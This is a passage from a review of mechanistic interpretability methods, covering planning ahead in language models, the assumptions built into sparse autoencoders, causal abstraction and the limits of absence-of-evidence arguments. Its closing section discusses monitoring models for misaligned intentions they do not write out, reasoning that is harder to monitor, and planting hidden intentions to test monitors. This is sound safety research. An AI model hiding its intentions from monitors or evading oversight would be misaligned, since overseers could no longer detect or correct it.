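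Du and colleagues also found that with a small model's "thinking" mode turned on, 61% of its responses were likely to succeed from the first step, up from 24%. They concluded that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But the chance of success at the first step includes the benefit of the reasoning that follows, so a high chance shows only that the model will probably find the answer. To test whether the model already has the answer, a researcher has to cut the reasoning short, as *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) does after each sentence.

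### Preparing for a later word

A pass can also prepare for words the model hasn't written yet. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes "pre-caching", in which the model computes something specifically for later use, from "breadcrumbs", in which information that helps with the current token also happens to help with later ones. The paper found little pre-caching in GPT-2 and more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation in Gemma 2, because the features most useful for predicting later tokens also tended to help with the current one. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead models looked depended on the task, with only a few tokens on artificial grammars but more on path-finding problems.

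In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write a particular later word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They gave Qwen 3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" to fit a noun it hasn't written yet.

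The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-weight model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Its attribution graphs showed that features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching off such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many errors, even in mid-sized models. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen kept all other features fixed, so the noun features work partly through later features that promote "a" or "an".

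Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen recount that, when given a line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated a "rabbit" feature and wrote a line that led up to that word. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar circuits in other models.

Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and let the model write the second. In the larger models, the new rhyme appeared up to about 40% of the time. They then tested whether the earlier words of the second line had led up to the new rhyme. With the features still changed, the model produced the new rhyme about equally often whether those words came from the altered line or the original one. When the features were left unchanged, it usually returned to the old rhyme, even after the words from the altered line.

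The new rhyme therefore depended mainly on stored activity rather than on the words in between, which is the opposite of what the hint experiment found. The 14-billion-weight model kept a rhyme available for later, but the rhyme rarely shaped the rest of the line. In a minority of couplets, larger models had features for a specific upcoming word, and strengthening these features sometimes produced a fitting phrase such as "in the night".

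### Do correct explanations of each pass add up?

One reply to these concerns is that every pass is still feedforward, so researchers can analyse each one exactly and join the results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the whole output as one large circuit made of copies of the model, with the output of each copy feeding into later ones. This circuit has no cycles. If researchers record which token the software picked at each step, they can in principle use the circuit to trace every influence on a given answer, including influences that pass through the text the model has already written.

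Even a perfect explanation of each token covers only the text the model wrote. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of writing "Wait" at a certain point. It reaches the right answer 90% of the time if it writes "Wait" and 40% of the time if it doesn't. In a trace that contains "Wait", a graph for each token could explain the 30% and the probability of every later token. But the graphs couldn't show the 40%, which depends on text the model never wrote, and we need that number to tell how much "Wait" helped.

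A separate explanation for each token can also make a simple procedure hard to see. The unrolled square-root method used three boxes to show one repeated rule, and a trace of 4,000 tokens would have 4,000 graphs. Current attribution graphs also don't explain a single pass exactly, because they hold attention patterns fixed. In the couplets, for example, a graph would not show that features marking the approaching end of the second line make the model attend back to the rhyme in the first.

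Researchers can resample to find a step that changes the outcome, then use circuit analysis on the tokens where that step begins. Chang suggests using his own scores in a similar way. In the binary-digits problem, resampling identifies sentence 13 as the turning point, and a graph of its opening tokens could help explain why the model switched to decimal.

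## How far do a tool's mathematical assumptions fix its findings?

The features in an attribution graph come from a separately trained tool whose equations limit what can count as a feature, even before anyone looks at the model.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from one layer of a model, converts it into a long list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

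z = g(Wᵀx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. The function g sets negative or weak values to zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make this loss as small as possible over a very large number of vectors:

loss = Σ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z) )

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. R(z) measures how much activity the list contains, usually by adding up its entries, and λ sets how heavily that activity counts.

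This loss assumes that features are directions that add together and that only a few are active at once. It also treats each token position separately, because no term links one vector to the next. Transcoders generally share these assumptions.

The penalty on activity can determine which features an autoencoder learns. Suppose a model represents "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a red square is (1, 1). A dictionary with those two directions rebuilds the red square exactly, with strengths that add up to 2. A single feature of length 1 along the diagonal also does, with a strength of only 1.41. If the dictionary has room for two entries, the autoencoder will learn "red" and "square". If it has room for a third, then for the same model the autoencoder can lower its loss by adding "red square", and red squares no longer activate the other two.

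Something similar happens in real models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described "feature splitting", in which several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature in a smaller one. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) traces some of this splitting to the limit on how many features can be active at once. For example, language models place the days of the week around a circle. A single feature can only represent points along its own line, so if only one may be active at a time, the autoencoder needs a separate feature for each stretch of the circle. A larger dictionary can divide the circle into shorter stretches.

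Lubana and colleagues prove that if an autoencoder can use no more features at once than the number of dimensions in which the activity varies locally, then to be accurate it has to use different sets of features even for some points that are very close together. The number of features in a dictionary is therefore not a count of the model's concepts.

### Each design suits a different geometry

Autoencoders differ mainly in the function g. ReLU sets negative values to zero, JumpReLU also zeroes values below a learned threshold, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Researchers often choose among them by comparing how accurately each rebuilds the model's activity with a given number of active features. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice also determines which concepts an autoencoder can find.

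Their argument starts from the fact that g usually replaces a list of numbers with the nearest list of a permitted kind. For ReLU, a permitted list has no negative numbers, and for TopK it also has at most k numbers above zero. This rule and the linear step before it determine what shapes the region where a feature is active can have. For a feature to stand for one concept, its region must contain all of that concept's vectors and no others. So a design can give a concept its own feature only if one of the possible shapes separates the concept's vectors from the rest.

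To test this, Hindupur and colleagues built another design, SpaDE, whose features respond to distance from a learned reference point instead of to a direction.

| Design | Where a feature can be active | Concepts that can have their own feature |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from all others |
| TopK | In a set of pyramid-shaped regions | Those that differ in direction and need equally many features |
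| SpaDE | Near its reference point | Those that lie some distance apart |

The problem with a flat boundary appears even on a number line, with concept A at 1, B at 2 and C at 3. A ReLU feature is active everywhere on one side of a threshold, so any feature that is active at B is also active at A or C, and none can represent B alone. Yet the single feature relu(x) reconstructs all three points exactly, with activations of 1, 2 and 3. A researcher who checked only whether this feature was active, not how strongly, would see one concept instead of three.

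SpaDE can separate them with reference points at 1, 2 and 3. It scores each feature by the negative squared distance between the input and the feature's reference point, so the scores at B are −1, 0 and −1. It then finds the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is nearest to those scores. That list is 0, 1, 0, so only B's feature is active.

Hindupur and colleagues ran a two-dimensional version of this test, with clusters of points at different distances from the origin. They scored features by F1, which reaches 1 only if a feature is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but never above 0.5 on a cluster that it couldn't. SpaDE scored 1 on both, while TopK did somewhat poorly on both.

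A second test used five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK used the same number of features for every cluster and accounted for 80% of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

The pattern partly carried over to trained networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had a perfect feature for each part of speech, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE had the most selective features for all ten image classes and perfect ones for a few, including French horn and petrol pump.

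Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE around the two properties they were testing, so its success is better evidence for their argument than for using SpaDE on language models. SpaDE also has its own bias, and in the two-dimensional test it split one cluster in two. All the tests used mutually exclusive concepts, but a sentence can be in the past tense, sarcastic and about France at once. A low F1 score also doesn't mean that the autoencoder lost the concept, because that inference assumes each concept has its own feature. On the number line, the value of relu(x) still identifies B, much as magnitude gave a token's position in the onion code.

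Hindupur and colleagues suggest that mismatches of this kind may help explain why retraining an autoencoder can produce different features, a problem they cite from two earlier papers. Because the features can change, it is risky to treat one dictionary as the model's own list of parts.

### One token at a time

The sum in the loss has a statistical meaning. Lubana and colleagues show that minimising it amounts to looking for the most probable features under the assumption that

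P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

where z₁ to z_T are the features at successive tokens and P is the same throughout. Under this assumption, the features at one token carry no information about those at the next, and the 500th token should need about as many features as the fifth.

Neither assumption holds in language models. In two models, Lubana and colleagues found that the activity varied in more dimensions as the text went on. The vectors of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in the current token's vector. An autoencoder can still learn a feature that stays active for a whole paragraph, but its training doesn't specifically encourage this.

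Lubana and colleagues therefore built a tool, Temporal Feature Analysis, that splits each vector into a part predicted from a weighted average of earlier tokens and a remainder described by an ordinary sparse code. On web text, it rebuilt the activity of Gemma 2 2B as accurately as the best standard autoencoder, with both at a normalised error of 0.139, but the two tools described different things. The table compares their codes with the slowly and quickly changing parts of the model's activity, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities.

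| Code | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| New tool, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New tool, remainder | 0.19 | 0.75 |

This result is partly built into the method, since a weighted average of earlier tokens will tend to change slowly whatever the model does. Two other tests are more informative. In 50 short stories, the predictable part was much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events, while standard codes showed little similarity in either case. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the predictable part grouped the words by the correct reading, while standard codes grouped them by the misleading one. Someone with only the standard codes might have concluded that the model misread the sentence.

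Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their tool makes a similar assumption about the remainder, which may also depend on earlier tokens. The tools rebuild the activity equally well, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between their descriptions.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also begin with a proposed algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network does so. It requires a way to translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables, so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

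A standard test case is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for it is

p = (first item = second item)

q = (third item = fourth item)

answer = (p = q)

On the input K K L M, p is true and q is false, so the answer is "no". On N O R R, p is false. If we replace the first input's p with the second's, both variables are false and the answer becomes "yes". A researcher makes the same swap in the network by activation patching on the part of its state that is supposed to hold p. If the network's answers change as the algorithm's do over many such swaps, this is evidence that the two match.

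The part that holds p is hard to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that Geiger and others had looked for p and q in separate groups of neurons in a network trained on this task and failed to find them. They found both after rotating the network's state, which describes the same vector along new axes. The swap then applies a map φ to the state, replaces the coordinates that hold p, and applies the inverse of φ to return to the network's own units. Training chooses φ so that the network's answers after swaps agree with the algorithm's. The score is the percentage of new swaps on which they agree.

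A rotation is a linear map, but the theory doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when φ can be any map that loses no information. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions:

| Condition | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts | There is always room for more states among the real numbers |
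| Different inputs produce different states at every layer | The map can identify the input from the state |
| At every layer, some state leads to each possible answer | The map can choose a state that gives the required answer |
| The algorithm's steps fit into the layers in order, with a unit to spare in each | Every variable has a place |
| The network performs the task correctly | The two agree when nobody swaps anything |

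These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that the second one almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

The proof works because φ can act as a lookup table. Each state identifies its input, so φ can look up the values of p and q for that input and write them into separate coordinates. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The inverse of φ must map this combination to some state of the network, and φ can be defined so that this state leads to the algorithm's answer. In that case the map computes the answer and the network only outputs it, so their perfect agreement is not evidence that the network ever compared p with q.

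### A layer pattern that depends on the map

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily training finds such maps. They trained a three-layer network on the equality task until it was over 99% accurate, then looked for the algorithm's variables at each layer. With rotations, the first layer was easy to match to the algorithm, but the score fell substantially at the third, as earlier work had reported. With flexible non-linear maps, the score was close to perfect at every layer.

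This is the most direct evidence so far that a layer pattern can come from the tool, because only the kind of map changed while the task and the algorithm stayed the same. A researcher with only the first result might conclude that the network compares the pairs early on, while one with only the second would see no difference between the layers.

The flexible map isn't necessarily more reliable. If the third layer still contains enough information about the four items, the map can compare them itself, as a powerful probe can. The network may also have combined p and q by then and no longer hold them separately, in which case the rotation gave the right answer. The first result shows that rotations reach p and q more easily in the first layer. Concluding that the network computes them there requires an added assumption about how it stores them.

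The flexible maps also scored well on networks that can't do the task. On an equality network with random weights, they scored over 80%. For the indirect-object task, Sutter and colleagues proposed an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Flexible maps matched it perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, and to trained models with 31 and 70 million weights that can't do the task either. These networks don't meet the theorem's last condition, so the problem also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover.

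Flexible maps didn't always succeed. Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first item and works out the answer from it. All the maps scored around 50%, although further tests suggested that the network's state does identify the first item. The researchers attribute the low scores to the maps' limited capacity. A map can therefore score low because it is too weak, as well as high because it is too strong.

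### What justifies a simple map?

One defence of linear maps is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's state. It can therefore use a variable directly if the variable lies along a direction in that state, but not if only a complicated map can extract it. Geiger and colleagues consider this a reasonable rule of thumb for what a network can easily use.

They add that no one had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But they also describe a large body of work that looks for variables in language models using only linear maps, and such work would be unlikely to find a variable stored non-linearly. The small recurrent networks with the onion code did store and use information that linear tools missed, so the rule that networks store information linearly has exceptions.

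The Pythia model with 410 million weights began to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps. The score of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's ability, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues are therefore inclined to trust the linear map, but say they can't justify this preference formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

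The other defence relies on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived match shows, in a minimal sense, that the network implements the algorithm, because it lets a researcher control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such match explains much. If a child who does the equality task with shapes and faces is really comparing the pairs, she should also be able to do it with arrows that point up or down, once she can tell them apart. If she is using a lookup table of shapes and faces, there is no basis for predicting how she would do with arrows.

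Sutter and colleagues largely agree, and describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a map on indirect-object sentences with one set of names, it failed on sentences with different names. The same kind of map had passed an ordinary test on new sentences, so besides withholding some examples, a test has to change something the map could have memorised.

Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. This is better evidence for a linear match than a high score on the original task, but it supports only the maps that passed this test, not linear maps in general.

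### Algorithms with loops

The algorithms in these experiments have no cycles, although the theory allows them. Sutter and colleagues note that cycles are permitted by the definitions Beckers and Halpern published in 2019 and by a later general account by Geiger and others. Sutter and colleagues prove their own theorem only for algorithms without cycles and leave those with cycles to future work. Geiger, Harding and Icard also exclude cycles, for simplicity.

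Cycles complicate the theory because the equations may no longer have exactly one solution. Take the memory unit in the alarm circuit, and let m be 1 if the unit is on. Its equation is

m = 1 if the light is flashing or m = 1, and 0 otherwise

When the light is off, both m = 0 and m = 1 satisfy the equation. It doesn't determine which is correct, because that depends on whether the light flashed earlier. Geiger and colleagues mention the usual remedy, unrolling the loop, which leaves a single solution for any starting state.

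Causal abstraction can therefore represent a loop, either directly or unrolled. But unrolling makes it easier for a flexible map to produce a match that doesn't reflect the model's computation, because the map could use a different lookup table at every step. In a looped model, the same weights process the state in every round, so a researcher could reasonably require one map to work for all the rounds.

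## How can a missing mechanism be told from one the tools cannot see?

If researchers search a model for a readable mechanism and find none, either the model has no such mechanism or their tools have missed it. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott lean towards the first explanation in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through weak, non-linear connections. They think researchers should study patterns across many neurons instead of working up from the smallest parts, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule.

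Part of their argument is that an advanced model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should be able to do the same things. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against a short explanation of a single behaviour, just as one sentence can explain how to look up a word in a dictionary with many entries.

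They also point to disappointing results. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different collection of texts. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that were involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

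Hendrycks and Hiscott give two possible reasons for the trouble with sparse autoencoders. Concepts may be spread too widely across the network, or the model may not use concepts that people would recognise. In the first case, a mechanism may exist that the tool misses.

### Complex systems with separable parts

A complex system can still have parts that researchers can study separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example was heat flowing through a building whose insulated rooms contain cubicles.

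Suppose two cubicles in one room differ by 10 degrees, and this gap halves every minute. The room's average temperature differs from the next room's by 20 degrees, and that gap shrinks by 1% a minute. After five minutes the cubicles are 0.3 degrees apart, but the rooms are still 19 degrees apart. One can study each room by itself over a few minutes, and needs only the average temperature of each room over several hours.

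If a language model is nearly decomposable, a few groups of parts should account for most of a behaviour, and adding the connections between groups should improve the explanation only slightly. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, the explanation should improve slowly as researchers add parts, because many parts each contribute a little.

One result suggests that most weak contributions matter little on average. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a test by the interpretability company Goodfire on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. But the average would rise by the same amount if the loss doubled on 2.9% of tokens that originally had average loss and stayed the same on the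 rest, and those tokens could be the unusual cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about.

Whether a system looks decomposable also depends on what researchers measure. Suppose a system has two parts, u and v, that never interact. At each step, u shrinks to 0.9u and v to 0.5v. If a tool measures x = u + v and y = u − v instead, the same system follows the rules

x → 0.7x + 0.2y

y → 0.2x + 0.7y

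Each quantity now seems to depend on the other, so a researcher who had only x and y could mistake a poor choice of units for a system without separate parts.

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson treat decomposition as a research strategy that can fail. Researchers divide a system into functions and parts, then assign functions to parts. If no single part accounts for a function, they can look for several parts that share it, and then for parts that depend on one another. On this view, failing to find a single attention head responsible for a function is a normal stage of research, not a sign that the model has no mechanism for it.

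In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that some good explanations in neuroscience never assign functions to parts. They conclude that either the idea of a mechanism must be broadened or some explanations are not mechanistic. The fixed points of a recurrent network may be an example, because they explain why a memory lasts without assigning a function to any individual unit.

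### What complete access settles

Interpretability researchers can observe far more than neuroscientists can. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight and activation, so the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity. They can also change one number, run the same input again and restore the model exactly, which nobody can do with an animal.

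Researchers can even use known wiring to prove that some mechanisms are absent, such as a loop within an ordinary transformer's forward pass. But a full wiring diagram doesn't explain everything the system does. A complete map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain its behaviour, as He and colleagues note, and Jonas and Kording's lesion method gave misleading results even with complete access to a simulated chip.

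A language model's weights can suggest connections that play no useful role. Suppose a model stores three features, A, B and C, as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A later unit detects A by measuring activity along A's arrow. A adds 1 to the unit's input, but B adds −0.5, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. In the weights, B therefore appears to suppress the unit. If the unit sets negative values to zero, B alone has no effect on its output, and the connection matters only when A and B appear together.

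*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) uses the term "interference weights" for connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many pairs of connected features were never active together across millions of tokens. In an earlier toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the model was trained to implement. Researchers may therefore need to test a connection's effect as well as read its weight.

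### When finding nothing is evidence

A failed search is only informative if the tool would probably have found the mechanism. Let p be the probability that the mechanism exists before the search, s the chance that the tool finds it if it exists, and f the chance of a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the probability that the mechanism exists becomes

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

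With a prior probability of p = 0.5 that the mechanism exists and a false positive rate of f = 0.05, a failed search lowers the probability from 50% to 5% if the tool finds 95% of such mechanisms. If the tool finds only 20% of them, the probability falls only to 46%.

To estimate s, researchers need networks whose mechanisms are already known. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) mentions several benchmarks that make this easier, including Tracr, which turns a written program into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench, which trains transformers to follow a known circuit.

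A tool's score on a known network can depend heavily on the settings, as ACDC's did on two toy transformers with known programs. A tool can also reproduce a known network's output perfectly and still miss one of the network's steps, as the cross-layer transcoder did.

For looped models, the ring task used by Sesodia and colleagues comes close to a planted test, in which the mechanism is known to be present. The logit lens usually missed some of the steps that probes found in this task, so failing to find steps with the lens would be weak evidence that a looped model takes none. But although the steps of the task are known, a network could learn to solve it another way.

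It would be easy to plant a computation that is both distributed and recurrent. Take the memory unit from the alarm circuit and spread its one bit evenly over a hundred units, all of which receive the stored value m at the next step. If n units are working and there is no new input,

m(t+1) = (n/100) · tanh(2m(t))

The table shows where m settles if the memory starts "on". For comparison, the last column gives the result if the same units only relay a constant signal, with no loop.

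| Units silenced | Stored value with the loop | Value without the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.48 |

A researcher who silenced one unit at a time would see almost no effect in either network. Silencing many units together shows that they share a function, and the size of the loss reveals the loop. A tool that can't tell these two networks apart shouldn't be used to argue that a model has no loop.

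### Neurons that became readable

Some mechanisms that seemed to be missing may have been there all along. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the median neuron in a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for readability. That year, an OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen 3 32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

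These figures come from different models and scoring rules, so they don't isolate the effect of better tools. Cammarata gives an example that does, in which a tool that used only the text before each token made a neuron for the *Titanic* appear to have unrelated functions too. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

Cammarata's evidence from an older image model, InceptionV1, is harder to interpret. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. After the architecture was changed, with model size and training data kept the same, 99 to 100% were easy to read. Cammarata blames both weak tools and the original design, so some of the readable neurons may have been absent until the design changed. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job for a neuron. Being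 able to read individual neurons also doesn't explain how thousands of them work together.

### Agreement between tools

When two tools with different assumptions agree, as neuron circuits and transcoders did on the "Texas" step, the finding is less likely to be an artefact of either. But both methods froze attention, so their agreement can't rule out a further role for attention.

Circuits can also agree because of the rule used to choose their components. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance. The overlap between the ten top-scoring attention heads was much higher, but it fell sharply once they broke ties at random.

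Suppose the same 30 heads tie for ten places in both models. A rule that takes the lowest-numbered heads will choose the same ten in both, while two random choices would share only 3.3 heads on average. Researchers therefore have to compare any overlap with what the same rule would produce by chance. Low overlap is ambiguous too, because the models may work differently or the method may have found different parts of similar mechanisms.

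### Joint interventions and new inputs

Testing components together can expose work they share, as in the planted memory and in Gong and colleagues' search for backup heads. Sheng and Fu also did this, using some tasks that needed one rule, such as proving "p and q" from separate proofs of p and q, and others that combined rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" with no proof of r. They found the components that appeared in the circuit for a combined task but not in the circuits for its single rules, and removed them together from a sparse model. Accuracy fell on the combined tasks but largely held on the single-rule tasks. This is consistent with a separate mechanism for combining rules, although the combined tasks may just be harder and so easier to disrupt.

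A correct explanation should also predict what the model does with unfamiliar inputs. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. Ordinary testing had not predicted this, but researchers found neurons that responded both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made such mistakes easy to explain and predict. The paper gives no success rate for these predictions. Taufeeque and colleagues' test of their Sokoban network on a larger board was more specific.

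A prediction about a mechanism can fail even if the mechanism is real. When the format of the Chinchilla task changed, the model may have used the same mechanism along with parts the researchers had not found, or it may have switched to another mechanism. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by repeating the search on the new format and then testing both sets of parts on both formats.

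### Changing the unit or the level

Hu and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing what to try after a result like this. Researchers choose a unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, and check whether the model uses the information they find there. They then work out what the unit does with that information, how it depends on other units, and what stays the same in other conditions or in models trained from a different random start. At every step, they check how much the result depends on the measurement.

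Researchers may need to reconsider the unit they chose to study. If they find a selective neuron, they can check whether the rest of the population can still perform the computation without it. If they find a pattern across many neurons, they can check whether a small circuit is enough to produce it. Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different individual features but reproducible subspaces, the sets of directions that the features occupied. In that case, the subspace is a better candidate explanation than any one feature.

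The mouse experiment on the two halves of the motor cortex shows how the procedure separates explanations. Each half might maintain its own activity, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. The results of silencing one half and then both supported partial redundancy, in which each half can help the other. But the procedure has no rule for when to stop looking, so it can't by itself establish that a mechanism is absent.

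He and colleagues recommend working at all three of Marr's levels, because each limits what is possible at the others. To study deception in a language model, researchers would first define what counts as deceiving and when the model does it. They would then compare possible procedures, including how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and look for the parts that carry them out. Without a clear definition, they might look for one mechanism behind several different behaviours and wrongly conclude that the model has none. He and colleagues say that most interpretability research has focused on the physical parts and neglected the definition.

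### Building models from localized parts

Developers could instead build models whose functions sit in separate parts. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, start from a type of model that gives each input its own function:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a constant, and anyone can read off the contribution of each input. Many tasks also depend on combinations of inputs, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Seet and colleagues therefore suggest hardware with more powerful individual parts and less communication between them, but they support this with an analogy to simpler models, not a test.

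They also cite "brain-inspired modular training", which penalises a network's connections. It made networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance, but only on small tasks. Results from Sheng and Fu's models suggest that the effect of a related approach, setting most weights to zero, depends on the training data. A model with 75% of its weights at zero still did well after training on a narrow range of proof formats. More varied formats lowered accuracy, especially at that sparsity.

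A localized model would be easier to explain, but it wouldn't show how existing models work, because they may perform a task differently. Building one would prove only that separate parts can perform it. Sheng and Fu's sparse and ordinary models overlap little, which is a reason not to assume that an explanation of one applies to the other. Localized models could still help test tools, since a tool that fails even on them is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere.

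### Where Anthropic's team now stands

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving more immediate problems. Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey, the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at several levels of abstraction.

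Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency, and they don't imply that a full explanation is impossible. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants to detect misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words, and to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour.

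Finding no sign of a hidden intention is reassuring only if the monitor usually detects such intentions when they exist. Researchers can estimate how often it does by planting hidden intentions in test models, but the estimate may be too high if real ones take a different form.
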